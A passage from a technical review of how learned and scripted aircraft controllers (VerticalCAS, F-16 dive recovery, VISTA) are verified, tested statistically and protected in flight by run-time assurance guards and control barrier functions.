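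The same arithmetic applies to the other descent rates and to slower pilots, who may pull up at as little as g/4. The table gives the smallest gap in feet at any whole second, assuming the intruder starts at −129 feet and the network tells the pilot to climb or stop descending straight away.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Strongest, g/3 | Middle, 7g/24 | Weakest, g/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 111.5 | 108.8 | 106.1 |
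| 22.5 | 105.5 | 102.8 | 97.7 |
| 25.5 | 99.5 | 94.8 | 88.7 |
| 28.5 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 79.4 |

These numbers match every VerticalCAS verdict in the 2026 competition. With a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the cases at 19.5 and 22.5 and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved only the case at 19.5. No run took longer than 0.4 seconds.

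The violation at 22.5 therefore results from a slow pilot. If the network responded one second late at 22.5, the aircraft would be within 90 feet of the intruder's altitude after two seconds, even with the strongest climb during the next second. Since the tools proved safety with the middle pilot, the network must respond at once from every start in the range.

As written, the requirement covers every sequence of pilot choices, and with up to three options in each of ten seconds there can be 59,049 sequences. The competition tested only two fixed strategies, so the case at 19.5 is proved for those two but not for every sequence. Always choosing the acceleration that is most dangerous at that moment does not necessarily produce the most dangerous sequence, because a different altitude can lead the network to a different advisory.

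### The full F-16 recovery

Nobody appears to have published a proof that covers the F-16 dive recovery in all 16 variables, with either the scripted controller or a learned one, though an obscure or older result is hard to rule out. The F-16 is not among the twelve neural-control benchmarks of ARCH-COMP 2026, whose largest plants have 12 variables. Sasaki and colleagues say future benchmarks should include richer plant dynamics. *Closing the Loop* states that solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear equations that real autonomous systems need.

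The proof is difficult even with few variables. In the easiest full dive case, 3Q, only the starting altitude and the centre of gravity vary. Splitting each of these into 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces, which is manageable if each takes a few seconds. But within each piece, a tool would still have to keep the set small for the whole flight, and several features of the benchmark make this hard.

The many control steps in a flight may make safety harder to prove. ARCH-COMP's cart-and-pole benchmark has only four variables, but its controller runs 50 times a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved the benchmark safe only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its width, and CROWN-Reach could not prove it safe. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make the bounds looser. The quadrotor proof covers 50 control steps, whereas a proof for a learned F-16 controller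 running 20 times a second would need to cover 300 for a 15-second flight.

The scripted recovery has no network to bound, but it switches modes. If the computed set includes some aircraft with level wings and others that are still rolling, the tool must follow both groups separately or merge them into a larger set. Small timing differences matter because, in the default dive, an aircraft that starts its pull-up 0.1 seconds later starts it 51 feet lower. The aerodynamic tables cause a similar problem whenever the set crosses between cells.

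The default dive leaves plenty of room for error. If the delay and the roll take two seconds, the aircraft loses about 1,080 feet before the pull-up and at most about 1,790 feet during it, so it would clear the ground by about 700 feet. The computed altitude could be wrong by hundreds of feet and the proof would still hold. The angle of attack needs much tighter bounds because it determines the lift and which table entries apply. The harder cases, which change the aerodynamic coefficients by 40% or more, leave much less room for error.

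Another approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes which states are safe before considering any particular initial set. For each point on a grid of states, it computes how close a flight from there comes to failure under the worst possible disturbances. For the F-16 this would be the lowest altitude of the flight, the same number that falsification tools use as a robustness value. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to the taxiing aircraft. It assumes that the network's position estimates are wrong by at most a fixed amount and lets the errors take their worst values within that limit.

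The method can be more precise than pushing sets through the equations, but the grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. The taxiing model has three variables, so a grid with 100 values of each takes up about 8 MB. The F-16 grid could leave out the heading and the horizontal position, which do not affect a dive over flat ground. But even with only ten values for each of the remaining 13 variables, it would take up 80 TB, and ten values are far too few for a variable like the angle of attack.

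Akinwande and colleagues' method, FaBRIC, works backwards without such a grid. It encloses the states that could lead to failure, and combines this backward calculation with the usual forward one. If none of the enclosed states lies in the initial set, the controller is safe. In principle, each calculation then has to cover only part of the flight, so its errors have less time to grow. However, running a neural network backwards is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output.

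CLIPPER applies the methods that worked for ACAS Xu to the closed loop. It combines the aircraft's equations and the network in one graph, computes linear bounds through all time steps together, and can split the set mid-flight as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, splitting mid-flight made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems. CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve problems in its comparison, more than any other tool, but it could not handle the quadrotor.

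It may be easier to change the network than to improve the tools. ARCH-COMP includes two controllers for the same robot navigation task, one with ordinary training and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into cells and give a single fixed command in each, so the tool does not have to bound a network. When a proof fails, their method changes the commands in some cells and tries again. It repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car. Anyone who attempts the F-16 with a learned controller can choose the network, so it would make sense to start with one trained or built to be easy to verify.

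## Estimating how often the controller fails

Nobody has proved that the F-16 recovery always works, so an engineer may have to settle for showing that it rarely fails. The simplest way is to simulate many flights from random starting states and count the crashes.

### What random flights can establish

Suppose a controller crashes with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent. The chance that n flights all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

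(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand flights without a crash put the crash probability below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For n flights without a crash, the 99% confidence bound is 4.6/n. If one of the n flights crashes, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The usual target for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is one in a billion per flight hour. Showing that the probability of a crash is below one in a billion per flight takes 3 billion simulated flights without a crash. At 45,000 flights an hour, the fast C++ version of the F-16 simulator would take 7.6 years on one processor core, or under three days on a thousand cores. A simulator that needs an hour per flight would take over 340,000 years on one core.

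A system that acts only in emergencies can fail more often than that and still be useful. The developers of Auto GCAS estimated that it would have prevented 98% of past crashes, and 150 flights without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%. The stricter target makes more sense for needless activations that endanger a healthy aircraft.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the starting conditions came from. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, simulated F-16 dives from several altitudes, with the same random attitudes each time. About 690 flights in a million crashed from 2,300 feet, no more than about five in a million from 2,338 feet, and none from 2,400 feet. An error of 38 feet in the assumed altitude thus changes the estimated crash rate more than a hundredfold. When the target is one crash in a billion dives, the distribution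 matters more than the number of simulated flights. If one real dive in a million begins in conditions that the simulation leaves out, and half of those end in a crash, the true rate is 500 times the target.

The bound also assumes that the engineer tests one finished controller. Suppose the engineer tests a controller, finds a crash, retrains it and tests again until a version passes. If ten versions are all slightly worse than the target and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

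### Reaching rare failures sooner

Importance sampling draws dangerous starts more often than they would really occur, then corrects for this when counting. If p(x) is the true density of a start x and q(x) the density used for sampling, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the flights that crashed

Suppose starting altitudes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,500 feet and a standard deviation of 200, and every flight that starts below 700 feet crashes. The true crash probability is 32 in a million, and plain random sampling takes about 3 million flights to estimate it to within about 10%. If the engineer instead centres the sampling distribution on 700 feet, half the flights crash. A crash that starts at 700 feet then counts as 0.00034 of a crash, and one that starts at 500 feet counts as 0.000006. About 450 flights give the same accuracy.

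Choosing q is difficult. If the controller also crashes in a region where q is very small, the sample will probably contain none of those crashes and the estimate will be too low. Adaptive versions start with a broad q and move it towards the failures found so far, but this helps only if the early flights reach every failing region.

An aircraft encounter involves a whole sequence of random events, such as how the pilot responds each second, so a good q is hard to guess. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which the US Federal Aviation Administration supported, uses reinforcement learning to find likely failures, and the method has been used to examine ACAS X. The learner controls the disturbances instead of the aircraft. At each step it picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as its reward. It gets a bonus if the encounter ends in an NMAC, and otherwise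 a penalty that grows with the miss distance.

Each reward is the logarithm of a probability. Logarithms add when probabilities multiply, so the total reward favours the most likely sequence that ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Suppose a pilot responds normally with probability 0.5 and accelerates the wrong way with probability 0.2. The rewards are −0.69 and −1.61, so the learner uses wrong responses only where they help cause an NMAC. An engineer gets one plausible failure to study. Its probability is not the total failure probability, because many other sequences may also end in an NMAC.

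To apply this to the standard F-16 dive, a user would first have to add gusts or sensor noise.

### Predicting crashes and repairing the controller

Dawson and Fan also look for failures that are both severe and plausible, but they change the controller during the search. They say the benchmark's scripted recovery cannot keep the aircraft safe over the intended range of starting conditions, so they keep it and add a neural network that acts only below a certain altitude. The network's weights and that altitude make up about 1,800 design parameters.

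The starting conditions follow normal distributions. Altitude has a mean of 1,500 feet and a standard deviation of 200 feet, and pitch has a mean of −36° and a standard deviation of 22.5°. Roll, roll rate and pitch rate all have a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 22.5° for roll and 22.5° per second for the two rates. About one start in twenty is a dive steeper than 74°. According to the height formula, an immediate 5 g pull-up from 1,500 feet at the default 540 feet per second is not enough to recover from a dive that steep, though a harder pull could still save the aircraft in some of these cases.

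Each flight gets a cost J, which is roughly

J = (200 − lowest altitude)/10

plus small terms for roll, pitch, angle of attack and sideslip. The search draws starts y with a probability proportional to

p(y) · e^J

where p is the assumed density of starts. Take a typical start from which the aircraft clears the ground by 100 feet, so that J is about 10. A start three standard deviations out that leads to a crash has a J of about 20, and the search is some 245 times as likely to draw it. If the crash needs a start five standard deviations out, the search is 12 times less likely to draw it than the typical start.

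The algorithm begins with ten random controllers and ten random starts. In each of 100 rounds, it first adjusts the controllers to lower their average cost on the current starts. It then takes the best controller and moves the starts towards ones where its cost is high. Both adjustments use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it depending on how much the target probability rises or falls. A version that follows gradients proposes better changes. With five proposals per round for each controller, and ten flights to score each proposal, adjusting the controllers alone takes about 50,000 flights.

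Dawson and Fan tested the finished designs on 100,000 new random cases. On the drone-formation and power-grid tasks, two rival methods appeared to have repaired every failure they had predicted, but the random cases still contained a long tail of failures. Dawson and Fan's method predicted the worst cases much better. Their F-16 experiment shows that the procedure runs on a realistic aircraft model, but they plot the costs without stating a crash rate for the repaired controller.

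The starts that the search draws do not give that figure either, because the scale of J affects how often each start is drawn. If the cost divided altitude by 20 instead of 10, the crash at three standard deviations would be only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as the typical start, although the aircraft would be just as dangerous.

The printed cost J also includes no penalty when the simulation stops because the aircraft has left the range of the aerodynamic data. A flight that stalls at 800 feet would end with a low cost and count as safe, unless the code handles this case differently.

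### How Part-X bounds the failing volume

Part-X estimates what share of the starts leads to a crash, and where those starts are. It treats all starts in the range as equally likely and proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate some flights in a box of starts and fit a Gaussian process to their lowest altitudes.
2. If the model's range of predictions is above zero everywhere in the box, classify the box as safe. If it is below zero everywhere, classify it as failing.
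3. Otherwise cut the box in two along a random variable and repeat with each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size or the simulations run out.

If the model predicts a clearance of 300 feet with an uncertainty of 50 feet at the worst point of a box, the lower limit is about 200 feet and the box counts as safe. If the prediction were 40 feet with the same uncertainty, Part-X would split the box. Part-X keeps testing boxes it has already classified and can reclassify them.

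Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times from each of several altitudes, with 5,000 flights per run, and compared it with random sampling.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs with a crash | Random runs with a crash | Part-X estimate, crashes per million | 95% interval | Lowest altitude Part-X found (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 671–702 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 0–12 | −0.4 |
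| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 0–9.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 0–8.6 | 0.2 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0–0.05 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not given | 61.7 |

The crash counts and estimates for random sampling are consistent only if each random run had well over 100,000 flights, so Part-X found more crashes with a small fraction of the flights. Near the edge, Part-X overestimates the crash rate, which is safer than underestimating it. At 2,338.4 feet, millions of random flights produced no crashes, which implies a rate below about 0.4 per million, whereas Part-X estimated 3.3 per million.

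The last column increases by one foot for each extra foot of starting altitude. The worst start in this range therefore loses about 2,338 feet at any starting altitude, and any dive from higher up is probably safe.

### A bound of zero and a crash in every run

In ARCH-COMP 2026, Part-X found no F-16 crash and reported a failing volume between 0 and 0 with 95% confidence. Four other entries reported a crash in all ten runs on the same stated ranges. One of them, Ψ-TaLiRo with Bayesian optimisation, comes from the same team and toolbox as Part-X.

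Part of the answer is that the intervals Pedrielli and colleagues published match the spread of the estimates between repeated runs, so this zero is not an upper bound of the 3/n kind. If every run returns zero, the interval has zero width, however few flights the runs used. Part-X had a budget of 2,000 flights per run. Ten full runs of random flights, or 20,000 flights, without a crash would support an upper bound of 150 per million.

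Other rows of the same table contain upper bounds that must be wrong. One requirement is that a car stays in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Khandait and colleagues report that Part-X found violations of this requirement in all ten runs with constrained inputs, yet the upper bound on the failing volume is zero. Random search needed 74 tests on average to find a violation, which suggests that over 1% of inputs fail. The table has the same contradiction for a requirement on a line of cars. The zero reported for the F-16 is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

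Part-X may have found no crash because the failing region is thin. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) left out any benchmark where random search found a failure in more than half of its runs of 75 simulations each. It kept the F-16, so crashes probably fill less than about 1% of the range. Part-X also assumes that the lowest altitude varies smoothly within each box, and a mode switch in the recovery can violate this. Part-X could then classify the whole range as safe with high confidence after a few dozen safe flights, and it stops once everything is classified. But Bayesian optimisation relies on a similar model and needed only 123 flights on average to find a crash, so it would be surprising if Part-X made this mistake in all ten runs.

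A difference in set-up seems more likely. The competition reports omit the starting altitude, but *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* gives it as 4,040 feet in the MATLAB version and warns that versions of the F-16 model can behave "wildly" differently. By the height formula, a 72° dive from 4,040 feet ends in a crash only if the delay and the roll together take about 3.5 to 5 seconds. The recovery that Pedrielli and colleagues tested must be quicker or pull harder, because it lost at most 2,338 feet even from dives at or past the vertical. If Part-X flew that recovery from 4,040 feet in the competition, the shallower dives there would probably clear the ground by more than 1,500 feet. Part-X's answer of zero would then be right for its model, and the other tools could still have found real crashes in their versions.

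This does not explain why two methods in one toolbox would have used different models. Khandait and colleagues do not list the model version or altitude for each tool, and they do not analyse the Part-X results in depth. Someone could settle the matter by running one of the reported crashes in the Part-X set-up.

### Probabilities for VerticalCAS

All the estimates so far depend on a distribution of starting states. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of a near mid-air collision separately for every starting state, so it needs a distribution only for what happens afterwards. Its VerticalCAS networks have four inputs because the intruder may climb or descend.

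They cut the input space into cells and use a verification tool to list every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell. A cell in which the aircraft have met horizontally with less than 100 feet between their altitudes gets a probability of 1. The calculation then works backwards, one second at a time:

P(cell) = max over advisories of Σ pᵢ · max P(cells that outcome i can reach)

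Suppose an advisory has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the most dangerous cells they can reach have bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, respectively. The bound for that advisory is 0.005 + 0.006 + 0.02 = 0.031. If the network might also give an advisory with a bound of 0.05 in the same cell, the cell's bound is 0.05.

Taking the worst case at each step makes the overestimate grow quickly. In a simplified test with the intruder descending at a fixed 90 feet per second, the first attempt gave a useless bound of 1.0 on the failure probability for an encounter 40 seconds ahead. Splitting the cells where the bounds of neighbouring cells differed most lowered it to 0.027. This took 12 million cells, about 5% of what a uniform grid of the smallest cells would need.

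For the full problem, Katz and colleagues guarantee that the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is below 6.05% from any state 40 seconds ahead, and below 4.73% when both aircraft start in level flight. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Random simulation could support a 6% bound for one starting state with only 50 flights, all without an NMAC, but it would have to repeat this for every starting state it covered and would still leave the states in between untested.

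Six percent is far too high for a real system, but the model is pessimistic. The pilot responds to each advisory a second late and, after any advisory other than "clear of conflict", has a 20% chance each second of accelerating the wrong way. The intruder changes its climb rate at random and never tries to avoid a collision. Every encounter in the model brings the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally, unlike most real encounters. Under the same assumptions, the original lookup table has only slightly lower failure probabilities than the networks, so most of the risk probably comes from the encounters and the pilot response model.

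The method also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the networks, one that Katz and colleagues say would have been easy to overlook. The method would not work for the F-16, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Statistical checks during training

A newer approach makes random testing part of training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train a network on a region of starts, then test it on fresh random starts and disturbances. Any failure goes into the training set and training resumes. If no test fails, they enlarge the region and begin again. The result is a controller together with a region in which, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of a failure is at most ε. The number of clean tests this takes follows from the same derivation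 as 3/n:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, that is about 3,000 tests.

Curcio and colleagues tried this on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor. The final regions had 6.14 and 224 times the volume, respectively, of regions that a mathematical method could certify. The quadrotor's figure is much larger because volume grows quickly with the number of variables, and a quadrotor usually has twelve, while a cart and pole has four. Spread evenly over the variables, both improvements make each range about 57% wider.

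The statistical method's larger regions also come with a weaker guarantee. The mathematical method covers every starting state in its region, as long as its assumptions about the dynamics hold, whereas the statistical method allows a small share of failures. The statistical method also treats all starting states in its region as equally likely. In twelve dimensions, only about one in 4,000 of these states lies less than halfway from the centre to the edge. The tests therefore concentrate on extreme starting states, which helps find weaknesses but probably does not match how often a real aircraft would encounter them.

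## Guarding a learned controller in flight

With run-time assurance, engineers don't have to verify the network if they can prove that the guard overriding it always keeps the aircraft safe. That proof still holds after the network is retrained, because it doesn't depend on how the network behaves. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having some confidence in the network, since they see a guard as added protection.

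### From proposal to override

The guard has a backup manoeuvre, such as a pull-up or a level turn, which ends in a condition the aircraft can safely keep up, such as circling at constant altitude. It is not enough for the aircraft to be above the ground now. The guard has to check that the backup would still work after the next command. One version repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The network reads the aircraft's state and proposes a command.
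2. The guard predicts the state one control step later if the aircraft follows that command.
3. From that predicted state, the guard simulates the backup manoeuvre and checks that it breaks no limit and ends safely.
4. If the test passes, the command goes to the aircraft. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The backup is still available in step 4 because the last accepted command led to a state that had passed the test. If the backup can keep the aircraft safe at the start and the predictions are correct, it can always do so later. This switching design is called Simplex, and Auto GCAS is an example.

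Suppose an aircraft must stay above a fixed floor and is descending at 160 feet per second. Its backup is a 2 g pull-up, which in shallow flight gives an upward acceleration of about 32 feet per second squared, so stopping the descent takes 160²/(2 × 32) = 400 feet. The aircraft is 430 feet above the floor when the network outputs a command to continue the descent. A tenth of a second later the aircraft would be at 414 feet, which still leaves room for the pull-up, so the guard passes the command. The next such command would take the aircraft to 398 feet, which is too low. The guard rejects it and starts the pull-up, which bottoms out 14 feet above the floor.

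The guard also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the test passes again, a network that keeps pushing the aircraft down can make control switch back and forth between the network and the backup, which wears out the actuators. A "latched" guard, such as Auto GCAS, avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met.

A guard can check the aircraft's state against a precomputed safe set instead of simulating the backup in flight. This is faster, but no such set is available yet for the F-16 dive recovery, so simulation is more practical there. At the speed reported for the benchmark's C++ version, simulating a ten-second recovery takes about 0.05 seconds, fast enough for ten checks a second on a similar processor.

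### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a limit that tightens gradually. It is a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The guard allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the aircraft cannot cross. Among the allowed commands, the guard picks the one closest to the network's proposal:

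minimise ‖u − u_network‖², subject to the barrier condition

For the altitude example, let H be the height above the floor, v the rate of descent and a the upward acceleration, so that dH/dt = −v and dv/dt = −a. The height H cannot itself serve as h, because its rate of change is −v whatever the command, and the condition would not restrict a. A function that works, adapted from an example by Hobbs and colleagues of a car approaching a wall, is the height that would be left after the backup pull-up:

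h = H − v²/(2A), with A = 32 feet per second squared

Its rate of change is −v + va/A, so for a descending aircraft the barrier condition becomes

a ≥ A(1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second and a descent at 160 feet per second, the guard requires at least the following:

| Height above floor (ft) | h (ft) | Smallest upward acceleration (ft/s²) | Smallest load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 160 | 0 | 1 g |
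| 480 | 80 | 16 | 1.5 g |
| 440 | 40 | 24 | 1.75 g |
| 400 | 0 | 32 | 2 g |

At 480 feet, the guard raises a network command of 1 g to 1.5 g but leaves a command of 1.8 g unchanged. A larger α makes the guard act later and more abruptly. With α = 4, it does not intervene in a steady descent until 440 feet, and the required load factor then rises from 1 g to 2 g over the next 40 feet.

In this example an allowed command always exists, because 2 g satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or positive. Engineers have to prove that an allowed command always exists for every barrier function they use. If h were designed for a 3 g pull-up and the aircraft could manage only 2 g, the guard would sometimes require a command the aircraft could not carry out.

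### What still needs proof

The backup has to work from every state in which the guard might use it. The calculation for the pull-up from 414 feet assumed that the aircraft reaches 2 g instantly. If the load factor instead follows its command with a time constant of half a second, the aircraft loses 476 feet and ends up 62 feet below the floor. Engineers can allow for such errors by computing a reachable set for the backup instead of a single path. This uses the same methods as a proof about a learned controller, but the backup is simpler and runs only briefly.

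Some engineers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, which brings back the problem of verifying a network. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose having a monitor check that network during operation, and only over the states the vehicle could reach in the next few moments. Covering the whole state space with 100 grid points per variable takes 10¹⁶ points for eight variables, while covering a single path takes about 100. The actual reduction is smaller because the exact path isn't known in advance. When a check fails, the monitor can trigger a fail-safe, which engineers would still have to verify. The paper's test case was a satellite rendezvous.

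The guard also needs an accurate estimate of the aircraft's state. If the aircraft in the example is descending at 168 feet per second but its sensors report 160, the pull-up takes 441 feet and ends 27 feet below the floor. If the sensors fail completely, having a guard can be worse than having none. Hobbs and colleagues describe a navigation fault that makes Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore has to stay inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

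Several guards on one aircraft can also conflict. If staying above the altitude floor requires at least 1.5 g and avoiding an aircraft overhead requires at most 1.2 g, no command satisfies both. Separate switching guards need an order of priority. One existing design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace while avoiding the ground. An integrated guard could look for a manoeuvre that avoids the ground and stays within the permitted airspace, but it costs more to develop and verify.

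*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out the evidence a US military airworthiness reviewer would need for a neural controller behind a barrier-function filter, including correct barrier functions that the filter can satisfy together, limits on outside disturbances, known delays, and adequate models of the aircraft and of how closely it follows commands. Even with all of this, the filter prevents only the hazards written into its constraints, so a filter that only keeps two aircraft apart does not stop either of them from stalling.

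### Barrier functions on the VISTA

The guard that Singletary and colleagues tested on the VISTA with a human pilot is based on barrier functions. It simulates a level 180° turn from the current state and takes h as the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the turn's:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose β is 0.01 per foot and h is 100 feet, so that λ is 0.37. If the pilot commands 0 g and the backup commands 2 g, the aircraft gets 0.74 g. The blend needs only h, so it avoids the usual filter's calculation of how the whole simulated turn changes with each variable of the current state, which takes a lot of computing when there are many variables.

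The simulated turn uses an eight-variable model. It treats the aircraft as a point that always faces its direction of travel, and it leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. Load factor and roll rate follow their commands with a simple lag. In this model, the blend provably keeps the aircraft in the safe set.

The guard completed all 14 test points over five flights. Besides the altitude and g limits, it enforced a geofence, a vertical boundary that the aircraft must not cross. In one test, the pilot tried to roll towards the geofence for about 25 seconds, while the guard kept the aircraft flying alongside it. In another, the guard banked the aircraft to 75° under a 4 g limit. Level flight at that bank requires 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g, which left almost no g available for climbing away from the altitude floor.

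The backup turn was tuned in simulation and with feedback from pilots. The published results compare commanded with measured values but include no comparison of simulated and real flights. The clearest mismatch with the model is the small overshoot in load factor, which the model's simple lag cannot produce. Singletary and colleagues suggest clamping the command more tightly or modelling the response in more detail.

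Three other problems appeared:

- The aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger response near the limit would reduce this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control there.
- The guard became active relatively far from the altitude floor. A better backup manoeuvre or a different blending function could let it wait longer.
- The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, which a model without changes in airspeed cannot predict. Limits on pitch and angle of attack might help.

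These remedies were still proposals when the paper appeared. The flights show that the method can run on a real fighter and withstand a pilot trying to defeat it, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points had been random trials, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate was below 19%, with 95% confidence.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses barrier functions to guard a neural network flying a simulated VISTA. The network flies straight and level towards another aircraft, and the guard has to make the VISTA turn away. The guard uses a simpler model of the aircraft than the simulation, whose model is based on flight-test data. When AI flew the real VISTA in combat trials, safety pilots could disengage it, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

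### The Have Leash analysis

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) examined what could go wrong if a guarded network flew a real aircraft. In their hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", a network brings a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman, either the VISTA or a Learjet, has a safety pilot on board.

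The analysis starts with a diagram of the signals that each part of the system sends to the others. For each signal, the analysts then work out what happens if it is missing, wrong, early or late, or lasts too long. This can uncover possible accidents in which every component works as designed. The accidents to avoid range from deaths to a failed mission, which counts as an accident because repeating the flight exposes the pilots to danger again.

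Three guards protect the aircraft:

| Guard | What it monitors | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Distance to the lead aircraft and the edge of the test range | Adjusts the network's command |
| Envelope monitor | Angle of attack, speed, load factor and similar limits | Gives control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | The whole flight | Takes control |

The three layers protect against collisions less than they appear to. The envelope monitor does not check the distance to the lead aircraft, and the filter uses the same position reports as the network. If the lead's reported position is wrong, both will act on the error, and the safety pilot may be the only one to notice.

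The wingman should therefore stay below the lead within 500 feet, where the safety pilot can see it. This is one of four "soft" constraints, which the network learns in training but no automatic guard enforces. The others are to stay behind the lead, close in slowly and avoid its jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues require the safety pilot to know that the filter does not enforce these constraints.

The analysis also revealed a missing check of the distances to the geofence and the lead aircraft, which the system must make before the network takes over. If a test begins too close to either, the filter may have no safe command left. Other requirements cover lost or implausible data, and if the filter fails, control must pass automatically to the safety pilot. It remained unclear how much margin the filter needs to keep the envelope monitor from repeatedly ending the test, and what rates of missed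 dangers and false alarms are acceptable.

### Interference and dependence

The main objection to guards is that a cautious one interferes with the mission. In the altitude example, the 2 g backup needs 400 feet to stop the descent, while a 5 g pull-up would need only 100. The gentler guard therefore puts 300 feet of usable height off limits at that rate of descent. A network that does not account for the guard may also keep issuing commands that trigger it, which makes the aircraft oscillate.

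Training the network with the guard switched on can reduce these conflicts, but the network may learn to rely on the guard. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers with different guards or none, and tested them with the guard on and off. They conclude that training with a guard "always runs the risk of forming dependence". In *CBF-RL* (2025), a controller trained only with a barrier-function filter performed well with the filter on but much worse without it. A controller trained with both the filter and a reward for safe behaviour could reach its goal without the filter.

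A guard can also help a controller perform better. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers for a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor learn how long to wait between commands. Without a guard, they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per run as with one. But when the pendulum controller's waiting time was fixed, the guard intervened in 80.6% of steps, so the network had little control.

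*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a guard need not reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach. The guard must be on during both training and use, and must override only commands that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Such a guard lets every safe command through, so the best safe behaviour remains available, and it replaces unsafe commands with safe ones. In the paper's experiments, the guarded controllers had no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as unguarded ones.

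The proof requires a perfect guard, and nobody knows the largest safe set for the F-16. The VISTA guard, for example, counts a state as safe only if a level turn works from there, although a climb might save the aircraft from other states. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses learned networks to approximate a perfect guard, and its controllers learn to avoid needless overrides. But a safety proof would then require verifying the guard's networks.

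A network's dependence on its guard matters most if the network might have to fly without it. Have Leash largely avoids this situation because the safety pilot takes control if the filter fails. An uncrewed aircraft would need another verified controller to take over, or a network that has also passed its tests with the guard switched off. The Have Leash plan would provide some evidence about dependence because it includes flights with one network trained with the guard and another trained without it.

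## What a simulated result says about a real aircraft

The methods described so far give results about a simulated aircraft. Whether a result holds for a real aircraft depends on what the simulator leaves out and whether the requirement covers everything that matters in flight.

### What the F-16 model leaves out

The benchmark gives the controller the aircraft's exact state, whereas real sensors make errors. This probably matters little for the scripted recovery. If an error leaves the wings banked at 10° when the aircraft starts to pull up, a 5 g pull-up from the default dive takes only about 25 feet more height. A neural network is less predictable because it can use all 16 variables and may react sharply to a small error in one of them. Leaving out sensor errors therefore tends to make a controller look better than it is.

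Leaving out delays has the same effect and is more serious, because a feedback loop becomes unstable if its corrections arrive too late. A textbook result guarantees that a linear-quadratic regulator tolerates a lag of at least a sixth of a cycle at its crossover frequency, provided that the linear model is right and the measurements are exact. Heidlauf and colleagues tuned their regulators to 10 radians per second, so a cycle takes 0.63 seconds and a sixth of it about 0.105 seconds. Suppose the sensors and computer add a delay of 0.05 seconds. Actuators with a time constant of 0.05 seconds would add another 0.046 seconds of lag at this frequency, and the total would use up over 90% of the guaranteed tolerance. The loop may tolerate more than the guaranteed minimum, but a simulator without delays can't show how much more.

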